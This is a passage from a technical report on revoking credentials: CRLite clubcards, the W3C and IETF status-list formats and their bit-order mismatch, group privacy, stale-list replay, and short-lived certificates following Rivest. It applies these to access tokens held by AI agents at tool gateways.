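Mozilla implemented CRLite soon after it was proposed but for years did not turn it on for everyone, partly because of its size. Schanck, who works at Mozilla, reports that by mid-2024 the average cascade had reached 18 MB and daily updates 800 kB, so a user would have downloaded about 26 MB every ten days. He replaced the cascade with a structure he calls a clubcard.

A clubcard has just two levels, each a table of bits that the aggregator computes by solving a system of equations. To look up a certificate, the browser uses the issuer and serial number to select rows of the first table, then adds up the bits in each column, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The bits are chosen so that a revoked certificate always gives 0 in every column. An unrevoked certificate has an even chance of giving 0 in any one column, so with six columns about one in 64 gives 0 in all of them. The second table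 has one column, which gives 0 for revoked certificates and 1 for the unrevoked ones that the first table didn't rule out.

If 1 per cent of certificates are revoked, there are 99 unrevoked certificates for each revoked one, and about 1.5 of those 99 get through the first table. Each revocation then takes six bits in the first table and about 2.5 in the second, plus a small overhead.

Clubcards save more space by dividing certificates into blocks by issuer. Revocation rates vary widely between CAs, so each block gets only as many columns as its rate requires, and a CA that has revoked nothing needs no rows. On 31 October 2024, the clubcard for 8.7 million revocations among 903 million certificates was 7.0 MB. The old cascade took about 15 MB, and even a theoretically perfect encoding that ignored issuers would have taken nearly 9 MB.

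Mass revocation is harder to compress. Schanck considers a CA with 180 million certificates that normally adds 0.29 MB to the clubcard. If it had to revoke all 14 million certificates it issued in one week, its share would grow to roughly 10 MB. Dividing certificates by expiry date as well as issuer would put the affected ones in their own blocks. If every certificate in those blocks were revoked, the CA's share would be only 0.27 MB, because a block takes almost no space when all its certificates have the same status. The worst case is revoking half of them, which would bring the share to 2.24 MB. In early 2025, Ivan Ristić, who writes about web encryption, doubted in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that browser makers' lists could cope with every revocation in a mass revocation event.

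### CRLite in use

Mozilla enabled CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, released in April 2025, and on Android in Firefox 145, according to Mozilla's *Enable CRLite on mobile*. Mozilla also planned to stop sending OCSP requests in Firefox 142 for domain-validated certificates, for which the CA has checked only that the applicant controls the domain.

Firefox users download an average of 300 kB a day, made up of a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and smaller updates every 12 hours in between. That is half the size of Chrome's daily CRLSet, which is far less complete. In Schanck's paper, the updates came every six hours and were about 54 kB each with the compression method in use. A method that Firefox did not yet support could reduce them to 26.8 kB.

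Mozilla's claim that CRLite includes all revocations applies only to certificates in the public logs, so some certificates that browsers encounter are not covered. In Firefox Nightly, the test version, CRLite handled 93 per cent of revocation checks. Another 5 per cent involved certificates outside the filters, which Schanck thinks were mostly new or from private CAs, and 2 per cent came from users who had not downloaded any filters. In the general release, CRLite's share of checks had risen to about 80 per cent by August 2025. During that rollout, the median time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

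The filters don't cover new certificates, because a log may take up to 24 hours to publish an entry and the aggregator leaves a margin of that length. Revocations are also delayed. A CA may take its full 24 hours to publish a new CRL, and the next update may be 12 hours away, so the exposure window can exceed a day and a half even if nothing fails.

Larisch and colleagues argued that complete revocation data would let browsers fail closed. A browser with a current filter no longer depends on a server that may not answer, which is the main reason for failing open. Browsers still need a policy for certificates that the filter leaves out. Users must also trust whoever builds the filter, because a mistake could block a legitimate site everywhere, so Larisch and colleagues proposed signed logs that outsiders could use to check each filter. The audit log in their prototype was 200 GB.

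### Let's Revoke and numbered credentials

CRLite needs its elaborate filters because serial numbers follow no common order. If the browser and the aggregator shared an ordered list of all certificates, the aggregator could send one bit per position. *Let's Revoke* (Smith, Dickinson and Seamons, 2020) proposes a way to get that order. Schanck describes the method and compares it with clubcards.

Under their proposal, the CA numbers the certificates that share an expiry date 0, 1, 2 and so on, and writes each certificate's number into it. Each combination of issuer and expiry date has a revocation vector, a row of bits in which bit *i* gives the status of certificate *i*. To revoke certificate 41,207, the CA changes bit 41,207 from 0 to 1. To check the certificate, the browser finds the vector for its issuer and expiry date and reads that bit. False positives cannot occur, because no two certificates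 in a vector share a position. The browser can delete the vector once the expiry date has passed.

Compression works well because most bits are 0. Schanck simulated vectors for a million certificates with 10,000 revoked, which take 125,000 bytes uncompressed. The general-purpose compressor used in *Let's Revoke* reduced them to 12,790 bytes on average, clubcards to 11,122, and a specialised format to 10,245, close to the theoretical minimum of 10,107.

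*Let's Revoke* would have required every CA to add a new field to its certificates, whereas CRLite works with the certificates that CAs already issue. That made CRLite much easier to introduce on the Web, where no single party controls the format. An issuer of agents' tokens controls its own format, so it can number its tokens from the start. Status lists for tokens use the same numbered layout.

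### Whether the conditions hold for tool gateways

CRLite depends on a nearly complete list of issued certificates and revocations. Certificate Transparency logs supply the certificates, and Mozilla requires CAs to disclose the addresses of their CRLs. Before Mozilla required this, its CRLite service missed revocations from CAs, such as Let's Encrypt, that published them only through OCSP. CRLite also depends on a vendor that controls and can update the verifying software. A handful of browser makers do this for most Web users.

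Linux programs outside the browser have no vendor that pushes revocation data to them. Windows and macOS include a central service for fetching CRLs, but on Linux each application has to fetch them itself. *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* (2025) lists the command-line tool curl, package managers and language runtimes among the programs that lack a shared way to check for revocation. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is paying for a tool called upki to provide one. It copies Mozilla's filters to the local machine, where other programs can query them offline.

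By July 2026, upki was available as an experimental preview that fetched new data every two hours (*Try the upki preview for Ubuntu*, 2026). With a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, curl refused to connect to a test site with a revoked certificate. Programs that replace OpenSSL's verification will need separate changes. Canonical aimed to include upki by default in Ubuntu 26.10 but warned against using the preview on production machines.

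A tool gateway could use upki to check the certificate of a public server it connects to, but not the token that an agent presents or a certificate from the company's private CA, because Mozilla's filters contain neither. The discussion of agents below is inference, since CRLite and upki were built for website certificates.

Inside a single company, both conditions can hold. The authorization server signs every token, so it can keep a complete register without any public log, and the company can install the same checking software on every gateway it runs. The Web's update schedule would be too slow, however, because the 51 one-hour tokens in the library job would all expire before a 12-hour update arrived. That delay comes from the logs and the delivery schedule rather than the computation. Schanck's aggregator could build and verify a clubcard for the whole Web in about five minutes on one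 workstation, so a company with far fewer credentials could probably send updates every minute or so.

When agents call other companies' services, neither condition holds. Each service may receive tokens from many issuers, and no public log records all the tokens. Companies might well refuse to contribute to such a log because it would show competitors how many agents they run and when. Each service's owner also chooses the software that verifies tokens. If a few gateway products came to dominate, their makers could distribute revocation data as browser makers do, but they would still need every issuer to supply it.

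## Status lists for tokens and verifiable credentials

An issuer that numbers its tokens can publish the status of all of them as a single string of bits, as *Let's Revoke* proposed for website certificates. Two standards define formats for this that issuers and verifiers in different organisations can share.

*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) defines a list for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a holder keeps and shows to others, such as a digital driving licence. It became a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Recommendation, or finished standard, on 15 May 2025. The Token Status List, which Looker and colleagues wrote at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers JSON Web Tokens and their binary counterpart, CBOR Web Tokens, so it suits the access tokens that agents usually carry. On 3 November 2026, its 21 June draft was in the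 RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication, and had reached its first edit. An agent platform that builds on it now can probably expect only editorial changes.

| | W3C Bitstring Status List | IETF Token Status List |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per credential | 1 by default, more allowed | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Position 0 | Left-most bit of the first byte | Right-most bit of the first byte |
| Compression | GZIP | DEFLATE in the ZLIB format |
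| Signed container | A verifiable credential | A JSON or CBOR Web Token |
| Cache time (TTL) | Optional, in milliseconds | Recommended, in seconds |
| Minimum length | 131,072 entries | None |

### Giving a token its position

When the authorization server signs sub-agent 17's token, it assigns the token a position on a list. It writes the list's address and the token's index, which is its position counted from 0, into a field named "status". The W3C format has the same two values in a field named "credentialStatus". Nothing else links a credential to its bit, so the list alone doesn't reveal which agent a position belongs to.

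Issuing a token doesn't change the status list, because the issuer fills a new list with the most common value, normally 0 for valid. An unassigned position therefore looks the same as one whose token is valid.

Longley and colleagues recommend assigning positions at random. Counting upwards is simpler, but it shows outsiders how recent a credential is and roughly how many exist. Random positions make the compressed list a little larger. If the 51 tokens in the library job had consecutive positions and the issuer revoked them all, the resulting run of 51 ones would compress to a few bytes. Scattered over 131,072 positions, the same revocations need at least 80 bytes. Consecutive positions would also show anyone watching the list that those tokens belonged together.

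An issuer can use many more status list positions than it has agents. Looker and colleagues require a new position for each reissued token, so that verifiers cannot link one visit to the next. Under this rule, an agent that renews its token every hour uses 24 positions a day.

### Valid, invalid and suspended

In the IETF format, each token has one status, stored as a number: 0 for valid, 1 for invalid (revoked) and 2 for suspended. Applications may define meanings for 3 and for 12 to 15, and the remaining values up to 255 are reserved. Since 2 does not fit in a single bit, an issuer that wants to suspend tokens needs at least two bits per token, which doubles the size of the list before compression. To revoke a suspended token, the issuer overwrites the 2 with a 1.

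The W3C format treats revocation and suspension as separate purposes, each with its own position and often its own list. A credential can have both, in which case the verifier checks two bits. An issuer can lift a suspension by changing the bit back to 0, but a revocation is permanent. Two further purposes are "refresh", which indicates that a newer version of the credential is available, and "message", for statuses that the issuer defines.

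The W3C validation algorithm mishandles these extra purposes. It sets its "valid" result to false whenever the status is anything but 0, whatever the purpose, even though a refresh by definition does not invalidate the credential. A verifier that acts on that result alone would reject a still-valid credential because a newer one exists.

An agent platform may not need suspension. Looker and colleagues warn that any status beyond valid and invalid reveals information, such as that an employee is under investigation, and they suggest considering revocation and reissue instead. A person may have to wait days for a new identity document, but an authorization server can sign a new token for sub-agent 17 as soon as the alarm turns out to be false. A one-bit list is then enough, as long as the issuer keeps its own record of which agents it has barred from renewal.

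### Publishing the list

To publish an IETF list, the issuer writes the status values into a byte array, compresses it and puts it in a separate signed token. This token contains the list's address and the time of issue. The issuer should also include an expiry time, after which nobody may rely on the list, and a TTL, after which verifiers should fetch a new one.

Because the list is signed, any server can host it, including a CDN that the issuer doesn't control. The host can withhold the list or serve an old one, but it cannot alter the list without invalidating the signature. Looker and colleagues also allow a message authentication code in place of a signature. Every verifier then holds the same secret key as the issuer and could forge a list, so this makes sense only where the issuer and the verifiers fully trust each other.

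Both standards let one party issue the credentials and another run the list. A company could leave token signing to its platform team and give the list to its security team, which could then revoke a token without access to the signing key. For this, the IETF draft defines a marking that a CA can put in a certificate to authorise its owner to sign status lists. Separating the roles also reduces the damage from a stolen token-signing key, since the thief can create new tokens but cannot clear a bit on the list. However, the thief could leave the status field out of the new tokens, so the gateway must reject tokens without one.

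### What the verifier checks

When sub-agent 17 presents its token, a gateway that follows the IETF rules works through these steps:

1. It validates the token itself, including the signature and the expiry time. If the token fails, the gateway rejects it and does not fetch a list.
2. It reads the list's address and the index from the token.
3. It takes the list from its cache or fetches it from that address.
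4. It checks the list's signature and expiry time, and checks that the address stated in the list matches the one in the token.
5. It decompresses the list.
6. It reads the value at the index and acts on it.

Comparing the two addresses in step 4 stops a thief from pairing a revoked token with the wrong list. An issuer may run many lists, all with valid signatures, and position 9 will be 0 on most of them. The W3C algorithm does not compare the addresses and makes the list's own identifier optional. It relies on the verifier fetching the list from the right address, so a verifier that accepts a copy from the credential's holder should compare the addresses anyway.

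The W3C algorithm makes two checks that the IETF steps lack. It confirms that the list has the same purpose as the credential's entry, so that a verifier doesn't mistake a suspension list for a revocation list. It also raises an error if the list has fewer than 131,072 entries.

Decompression also carries a risk. According to the IETF draft, a list of 100 million tokens, all revoked, is 11.9 KB compressed but expands to 12.5 million bytes. A gateway that accepts tokens from outside issuers should cap the decompressed size of a list.

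### One lookup by hand

The IETF draft gives an example with 16 tokens, whose statuses fit in two bytes, B9 and A3 in hexadecimal (10111001 and 10100011 in binary). Suppose sub-agent 17's token has index 9.

Each byte holds eight statuses, so the gateway divides 9 by 8 and gets 1 with a remainder of 1. Bytes and positions are both numbered from 0, so it needs position 1 of the second byte, A3, which is 10100011 in binary. Under the IETF rules, positions are numbered from the right, so position 1 is the second bit from the right. That bit is 1, so the token is revoked.

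Under the W3C rules, the gateway would find the same byte but count its bits from the left. Position 0 is the 1 at the far left and position 1 is the 0 beside it, so the credential is not revoked. The table gives all eight positions in that byte.

| Index | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF reading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| W3C reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

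The IETF and W3C readings disagree on half of the positions. In code, they differ only in how many places the program shifts the byte to the right before taking the last bit. For index *i*, the shift is *i* mod 8 under the IETF rules and 7 − (*i* mod 8) under the W3C rules.

Software that confuses the two orders always reads some other token's bit. If 1 per cent of tokens are revoked at random positions, that bit will usually be 0, so the gateway will accept about 99 per cent of revoked tokens. It will also reject about 1 per cent of valid tokens, which looks like an occasional glitch. A test on a list with no revocations would pass. Both standards warn implementers about this mistake, and the IETF draft includes sample lists for testing.

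The different compression formats offer some accidental protection, because a program that expects ZLIB data usually fails on GZIP data and reports an error instead of a wrong status. But some libraries detect the format automatically, and then nothing prevents the misreading. A common bit order would have removed the problem. In an earlier W3C draft of *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, Longley, Sporny and Steele (2024) asked implementers whether they wanted closer alignment with the IETF format, but the finished standard still counts bits from the left.

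With two bits per token, the gateway doubles the index to find the token's first bit. The list in the draft's second example is the bytes C9, 44 and F9. Index 9 starts at bit 18, which is position 2 of the third byte, F9 or 11111001. The pair to the left of the two right-most bits is 10, which is binary for 2, so this token is suspended.

### How large the lists get

Looker and colleagues calculated the size of a compressed status list for different numbers of tokens and revocation rates. They also compressed a plain list of the revoked tokens' identifiers, each a random 128-bit number, as a rough stand-in for a CRL. The table gives their results for a million tokens, in KB of 1,024 bytes. The last column is the entropy bound, calculated for this report.

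| Tokens revoked | List of identifiers | Status list | Entropy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.6 KB | 0.4 KB | 0.2 KB |
| 0.1% | 16.4 KB | 2.2 KB | 1.4 KB |
| 1% | 157.7 KB | 13.7 KB | 9.9 KB |
| 2% | 310.4 KB | 23.0 KB | 17.3 KB |
| 10% | 1.5 MB | 67.6 KB | 57.3 KB |
| 50% | 7.6 MB | 122.1 KB | 122.1 KB |

The entropy bound is the smallest average size that any lossless compression could reach if each token is revoked independently with the same probability. For *n* tokens and a probability *p* it is *n* · *H*(*p*) / 8 bytes, where

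*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At a 1 per cent revocation rate, *H* is 0.0808 bits per token, so a million tokens need about 10,100 bytes, or 9.9 KB in the table's units. The status list is 39 per cent larger, but the excess is only about 4 KB per download. The compressor used in *Let's Revoke* comes closer to the minimum, but nearly every programming language already includes DEFLATE, and ease of implementation was one of the draft's stated goals.

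Most of the saving over the identifier list comes from numbering the tokens. Any position on a list of a million fits in 20 bits, so an issuer could list the positions of the 10,000 revoked tokens in 24.4 KB. If only 100 tokens were revoked, their positions would take 250 bytes, less than the status list's 442. The status list is smaller when about 0.1 per cent or more of the tokens are revoked. It also never grows beyond one bit per token, so a mass revocation cannot inflate it the way it inflates a CRL.

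These sizes leave out the signature and the encoding. A JSON Web Token can contain only text, so the compressed list has to be encoded as text, which makes it a third larger, and signing encodes the whole token the same way again. The 13.7 KB list grows to about 24 KB. Looker and colleagues recommend also compressing the HTTP response, which recovers some of the increase. The binary CBOR format needs no text encoding.

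Large issuers can split their tokens among several lists, so a gateway needs to download only the lists that cover its callers' tokens. Grouping tokens by expiry date, as *Let's Revoke* does, also lets the issuer stop serving a list once all its tokens have expired. List size alone is a poor guide to a fleet's total traffic, which also depends on the number of gateways and how often they fetch.

### Group privacy

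An online status check has the same privacy problem as OCSP. Longley and colleagues give the example of a driver who shows a digital licence to enter a bar. If the bar asked about that one licence, the licensing office would learn of the visit. With a status list, the bar downloads the statuses of a large group of drivers, so the office learns only that one of them may have been there. Both standards call this group or herd privacy.

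The W3C requires at least 131,072 entries so that each credential is hidden in a large group. At one bit each, the entries take up 16 KB uncompressed. A list with only two revocations compresses to 135 bytes, so the added privacy uses almost no bandwidth. Other specifications that build on the standard may set a different minimum.

A status list that meets the minimum length of 131,072 entries can still cover very few credentials. A malicious issuer can create a separate list for each credential, fill the other 131,071 entries with zeros, and know whose status a verifier is checking whenever it fetches the list. The issuer can get the same result by giving each credential a unique address for its list, for instance by adding a parameter, or a unique signing key. A verifier that handles many credentials can detect separate lists and unique addresses by comparing the number of different addresses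 with the number of credentials.

An honest issuer can accidentally shrink the group of credentials that a request might concern by putting credentials with very different lifetimes on the same list. Suppose a list starts with 130,000 one-day credentials and 50 that last a year. From the second day on, any request for that list concerns one of the 50, even though the list is no shorter. A participant on the W3C's mailing list raised this case in June 2025. Sporny (2025), one of the standard's authors, acknowledged that the standard did not cover it and promised to add text to version 1.1. Putting credentials with similar expiry dates on the same list would avoid the problem.

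Hardman (2025), replying in the same discussion, thought that ordinary Web infrastructure already gives a fair amount of protection, even for lists shorter than the minimum. Caches and CDNs answer many requests before they reach the issuer, and a verifier can fetch lists on a schedule instead of waiting for someone to present a credential. A police department, for example, could download the lists of all 50 US states once a day. He also warned issuers not to allow requests for part of a file, since a request for a few bytes around one position would reveal roughly whose status the verifier wanted. His argument assumes an honest issuer, and he conceded that deliberate manipulation remained a concern.

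Alternatively, the holder can fetch the list and send it to the verifier with the credential, much as a website staples an OCSP response. The verifier then never contacts the issuer, and the holder can use a relay to avoid contacting it directly. Sporny doubted that many implementations do this.

Group privacy does not stop verifiers from tracking a credential. The list address and index form a unique identifier, so two services that receive the same credential can use it to link their records. A verifier can also keep checking the status bit after the credential is presented, and learn months later that an employer has suspended the holder.

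Much of this matters less when a company's agents call the company's own tools. The company owns both the issuer and the gateway and probably wants a record of every call, so it can use short lists and give each department its own. The privacy rules matter when an agent carries a credential that a third party issued to a person, such as proof of age or a bank's confirmation of identity. If a company publishes its agents' lists on the open Internet, anyone can count the ones and learn how many tokens it has revoked.

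### Old lists and long caches

An attacker can replay a signed status list until it expires, as with a CRL. Suppose the issuer revokes sub-agent 17's token at 10:25. A thief who has compromised the list's host can keep serving a list signed at 10:20, and it will pass every check. If the gateway accepts lists from the party that presents the token, the thief doesn't need to compromise the host.

If an attacker replays an old list, the exposure window depends on how long the list is valid, not on the publication interval or TTL. In the earlier example, the issuer published every 10 minutes and gateways cached for 5, giving a window of 17 minutes including clock error. If the lists were valid for 24 hours, a replay would keep the revoked token working until the token expired, as if there were no list. If each list expired 15 minutes after issue, the window would be 17 minutes even under attack.

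The sample status list in the W3C standard has no end date, and the one in the IETF draft expires 7,000 days after issue, a little over 19 years. Neither sample is binding, but developers do copy samples. A gateway can guard against stale lists by checking when each was issued and refusing any older than its own limit, as Looker and colleagues recommend for verifiers with a freshness policy.

Long cache times cause the same delay even without an attacker. The TTL in the IETF sample is 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours. If the issuer revokes a one-hour token with 30 minutes left, a gateway that fetches the list every 12 hours has about a 1 in 24 chance of picking up the change before the token expires. For agents' tokens, the TTL has to be much shorter than the token's lifetime for the list to be of much use.

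A CDN can add its own delay by serving a stored copy after the issuer has published a new list. If a gateway counts the TTL from when it fetched that copy, the two delays add up. Counting from the time of issue avoids this. Software that supports both standards can also confuse the units, because a 12-hour TTL is 43,200 seconds in the IETF format and 43,200,000 milliseconds in the W3C format. A program that read the larger number as seconds would keep the list for 500 days.

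Very short TTLs are also dangerous, because they can overload the server that hosts the list. If an issuer sets a TTL of one second by mistake, every gateway will request the list every second, and a malicious issuer could do this deliberately to flood someone else's server. Gateways therefore need both a minimum and a maximum for the TTLs they obey.

### Two tokens in one position

If an issuer gives two tokens the same position, revoking either one revokes both. Looker and colleagues forbid unintended double allocation, but an issuer can easily cause it by picking positions at random without recording which are taken. With 131,072 positions, the 51 tokens of the library job have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one clash, and 500 tokens have about a 60 per cent chance. An issuer can avoid this by shuffling all positions once and handing them out in order. If several servers issue tokens,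 each should have its own list or its own share of the positions.

Reusing positions is riskier than assigning two tokens the same position by chance. If an issuer revokes the token in position 9, then resets the bit to 0 and gives the position to a new agent, the old token works again unless it has expired. Short-lived agents use up positions quickly, but issuers have little need to reuse them, since a million new positions take up at most 122 KB uncompressed. Retiring a whole list after its last token has expired is safer, but this works only if every token has an expiry time.

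### Unreachable hosts and skipped checks

Looker and colleagues write that a gateway SHOULD reject a token if it cannot fetch the status list. In IETF usage, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, so a gateway that accepts tokens during an outage can still claim to follow the standard. Rejection is also a SHOULD when the list has a bad signature. Among the status checks, rejection is mandatory only for a token whose index lies beyond the end of the list. Longley and colleagues define an error for a failed retrieval but do not specify what should then happen to the credential.

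If a status list remains valid after its TTL has passed, a gateway can keep using it during a short outage without failing open. With a TTL of 5 minutes and an expiry time an hour after issue, a gateway can work from its last copy for most of an hour while it retries. An attacker can also replay an old list during that hour, so the issuer makes this trade-off for every gateway when it sets the expiry time.

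An issuer can also publish an index of all its lists, so that gateways can download every list before the first token arrives.

A status list only works if the gateway checks it. Software that doesn't recognise a field in a JSON Web Token normally ignores it, so an older gateway will check the signature and expiry time on sub-agent 17's revoked token, ignore the status field and accept the token. The issuer is unlikely to notice from its server logs, because a gateway that never requests the list looks much like one that gets it from a CDN. The logs also wouldn't show which tokens a gateway had checked, because each request covers the whole list.

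### Accumulators

Cryptographic accumulators offer stronger privacy. An accumulator condenses a set of credentials, such as all the valid ones, into a single short value. The holder of a credential keeps a small piece of data, called a witness, and uses it to prove that the credential is in the set without revealing which one it is. The verifier receives no index, so it cannot match the credential against another service's records or keep checking the credential's status after the visit.

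A drawback of accumulators is that holders generally have to update their witnesses as the set changes. Longley and colleagues cite ALLOSAUR, a design that aims to make these updates fast and private. Looker and colleagues wrote that in 2026 such approaches still had problems with scale and lacked a standard. High churn would make the updates more frequent, and a company that checks its own agents gains little from hiding them from itself. Accumulators are therefore more likely to be useful for the personal credentials that agents carry than for their access tokens.

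## Short-lived credentials that simply expire

A status list protects a gateway only if the gateway fetches the list and reads the right bit, and some gateways do neither. Almost every gateway checks the expiry time, so an issuer could skip revocation, make each credential very short-lived, and withdraw access by not issuing the next one. This may be the only option for tokens that the verifier checks entirely offline. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* calls revoking such a token "extremely hard or even impossible".

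### Rivest's case against revocation lists

The idea predates most of the Web's methods for revoking credentials. In 1998 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest concluded in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that most systems could do without such lists.

Rivest argued that the verifier should decide how old the evidence may be, because the verifier bears the risk of accepting a bad certificate. His example is an electronic badge reader on the door of a sensitive room, which may require proof of employment no more than a day old. If the company publishes its revocation list once a week, the reader cannot get that proof. For this reason, Rivest thought periodic lists were wrong in principle.

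He also wanted the certificate holder to fetch the evidence. A verifier that finds the evidence too old can reply that it accepts nothing older than a week. It doesn't have to store the request or contact anyone, which makes it harder to overload. The simplest fresh evidence is a newly issued certificate. An employee dismissed this morning may still have last month's certificate but cannot get one dated today.

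Rivest objected that an ordinary certificate is good until it expires unless the verifier hears otherwise, so the verifier must always check for revocation. Making certificates good until they expire, without exception, removes the check but tempts issuers to choose lifetimes that are too long. He proposed a compromise with three phases. The issuer guarantees the certificate until one date, expects it to remain good until a later one, and treats it as invalid after that. An agent's token might be guaranteed for five minutes and expected to remain good for an hour. A gateway could then accept a 40-minute-old token for reading a file but demand a new one for a payment.

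Rivest treated stolen keys separately. The owner of a stolen key would use that key to sign a note declaring it compromised. A network of "key compromise agents" would collect these notes and issue certificates of health for the remaining keys, so ordinary issuers would not have to deal with theft. He left open who else should be able to declare a key compromised. He thought that a paid online service should perhaps be able to report a customer's private key if the customer shares it with friends so that they can use the service for free. The same question applies to a tool provider that sees an agent's key in use from 20 places at once.

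### Who decides how fresh is fresh enough

McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, tried to separate the faults of revocation lists from problems caused by the settings Rivest had in mind. They compared three kinds of environment and found that lists were the most efficient way to distribute revocations in some of them.

They also disputed who bears the risk, according to Li and Feigenbaum's *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*. A shopper who sends a card number to a fake store has limited liability, while the real merchant risks its reputation, so the merchant may have more to lose than the shopper, who is the verifier. Li and Feigenbaum sided with Rivest on this point. The merchant and the CA can recommend a standard of freshness, but only the verifier can apply one, because only the verifier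 decides whether to accept the certificate. An insurer who covers the verifier's losses can also set a standard, and refuse to pay if the verifier ignored it.

Li and Feigenbaum reduced the verifier's decision to a short rule. Each credential has a fresh time *f*, the latest moment at which the issuer is known to have stood by it. A verifier that tolerates evidence of age *d* accepts the credential at time *t* if *t* falls within the stated lifetime and

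*f* ≥ *t* − *d*

Issuing a credential sets *f* to the time of issue. A later revocation list that doesn't include the credential moves *f* forward to the date of the list. Suppose a gateway sets *d* to 10 minutes and, at 10:25, sub-agent 17 presents a token issued at 10:00. The gateway needs either a list dated 10:15 or later that doesn't include the token, or a new token issued at 10:15 or later. Both provide the same kind of evidence, so the choice between them depends on their overhead.

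McDaniel and Rubin had a reasonable argument about efficiency. Li and Feigenbaum thought lists work best where a few well-connected verifiers, such as a company's internal servers, each handle many credentials, and proofs supplied by the holder work best where many verifiers each see only a few. A company's own tool gateway is the first sort of verifier. An agent that calls dozens of outside services deals with the second sort, and there Rivest's argument is stronger.

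### Four-day certificates for the Web

Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues turned Rivest's idea into a working design in *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (2012). A site owner who pays for a year gets a web address instead of a year-long certificate. A program on the site's server checks the current certificate every day and fetches a new one from that address as expiry approaches. Each certificate lasts four days, which was about how long browsers cached an OCSP response. To revoke a site's certificate, the CA stops answering the requests.

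Browsers needed no changes, because they already rejected expired certificates. Since there is no status check, the thief with the fake access point has nothing to block, and hotel login pages still open. The researchers built a small CA and an add-on for the Apache web server that could load a new certificate without breaking existing connections.

The add-on also checked that only the dates had changed in each new certificate, so the public key stayed the same. This weakens the design against undetected theft of the private key, because a website shows its certificate to every visitor and the thief can collect each new one by visiting the site. Short lifetimes shut out an undetected thief only if the key also changes at renewal.

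Topalovic and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. A CA that signs on demand must keep its signing key online, where an attacker may reach it. A CA that signs certificates in batches can keep the key offline, but an intruder may find a stock of certificates for the coming weeks, though these are useless without the matching private keys. An attacker who kept the CA unreachable for several days could take down every site that depended on it, and a browser whose clock was a week wrong would reject good certificates.

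Even after a site switches from long-lived to short-lived certificates, a thief may still hold a year-long certificate for a stolen key. One proposal is for browsers to remember which sites use short-lived certificates and refuse long-lived ones from those sites, and a version of this was built for Chromium.

CAs and browser makers then argued for years about whether such certificates still needed revocation information. *Short Lived Certificates* (Langley, 2012) quotes Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro, who pointed out that a key might leak soon after issuance. A required status check would then protect most visitors, because most attackers would not be supplying them with old "good" responses. An older study that Topalovic and colleagues cite lends this some support, as it found that more than 30 per cent of revocations came within two days of issuance. If those certificates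 had four-day lifetimes, their owners would have to wait at least two more days for them to expire.

Mozilla's Gervase Markham (2014), in *Short-lived certs*, compared a three-day certificate with a stolen one-year certificate whose thief has saved an OCSP response valid for three days. The risk is about the same, so removing revocation information from the short-lived certificate loses little. Robin Alden of the CA Comodo later objected to treating revocation as worthless because it was imperfect. Smith (2015), in *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, called this objection "a terrible mischaracterization" of his position.

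Markham's comparison assumes an attacker who can staple an old response or block a revocation check. That assumption is reasonable for the Web, but a thief who has copied an agent's token can usually do neither, so Hall's objection is probably stronger for agents.

Rivest's view that a new certificate is the best evidence has held up well. His main conclusion, that CRLs could be eliminated in most cases, has not held up, at least on the Web, where they became compulsory in 2024 for all but the shortest-lived certificates. He also wanted verifiers to set their own standard of freshness, but browsers accept a certificate on its last day as readily as on its first, and the CA/Browser Forum limits the age of the evidence by capping certificate lifetimes. His proposed network of key compromise agents never came into general use.

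### Lifetimes in current use

| Credential | Lifetime | How the holder gets the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Public website certificate | At most 200 days now, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029 | Proves control of the domain to the CA |
| Let's Encrypt short-lived certificate | 160 hours | The same, through automatic software |
| SPIFFE workload certificate | One hour by default in the SPIRE software | SPIRE checks the running program and replaces the certificate about halfway through |
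| OAuth access token | Set by the issuer, often about an hour | Presents a refresh token |

Let's Encrypt made its 160-hour certificates available to everyone in January 2026 (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). McPherrin gives reasons close to those of 2012, that revocation is unreliable and that a short lifetime makes the CA check control of the domain more often. The certificates are optional, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that the CA has no plan to make them the default. They suit operators who have fully automated their renewals. Ristić (2026), in *Consider Short-Lived Certificates*, notes that certificates valid for up to seven days carry no revocation information, so they stop working only when they expire.

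The 47-day limit for ordinary certificates will require at least eight renewals a year. Helme (2026) was struck by how quickly Let's Encrypt had gone below that limit. De Wet reported the CA's plan for 45-day certificates in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*. All of these lifetimes are long compared with an agent's task. Sub-agent 17 could finish its 20-minute task about 480 times before a six-day certificate expired.

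Shorter lifetimes help most when nobody thinks to revoke. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) looked for website certificates whose key was held by someone who should no longer have it. They found new cases at more than 300 domains a day where a key had leaked, about 1,200 where the domain had changed owners, and about 7,700 where the owner had left a hosting company that managed the certificate and still held the key. They had no data on how often anyone misused such a certificate.

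Ma and colleagues then simulated a cut in the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 90 and reported 75 per cent less of this risky access. That is close to the 77 per cent expected if such changes happen evenly over a certificate's life, because the average time left then falls in proportion to the lifetime. They also give lower ranges, a fall of 42 to 70 per cent in the number of stale certificates and of 29 to 67 per cent in the total days of staleness, and call the first range optimistic. Companies that hire outside firms to run agents will have the same problem when the contract ends, and short lifetimes should help in the same way, as long as somebody also stops the renewals.

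### Renewal is where revocation happens

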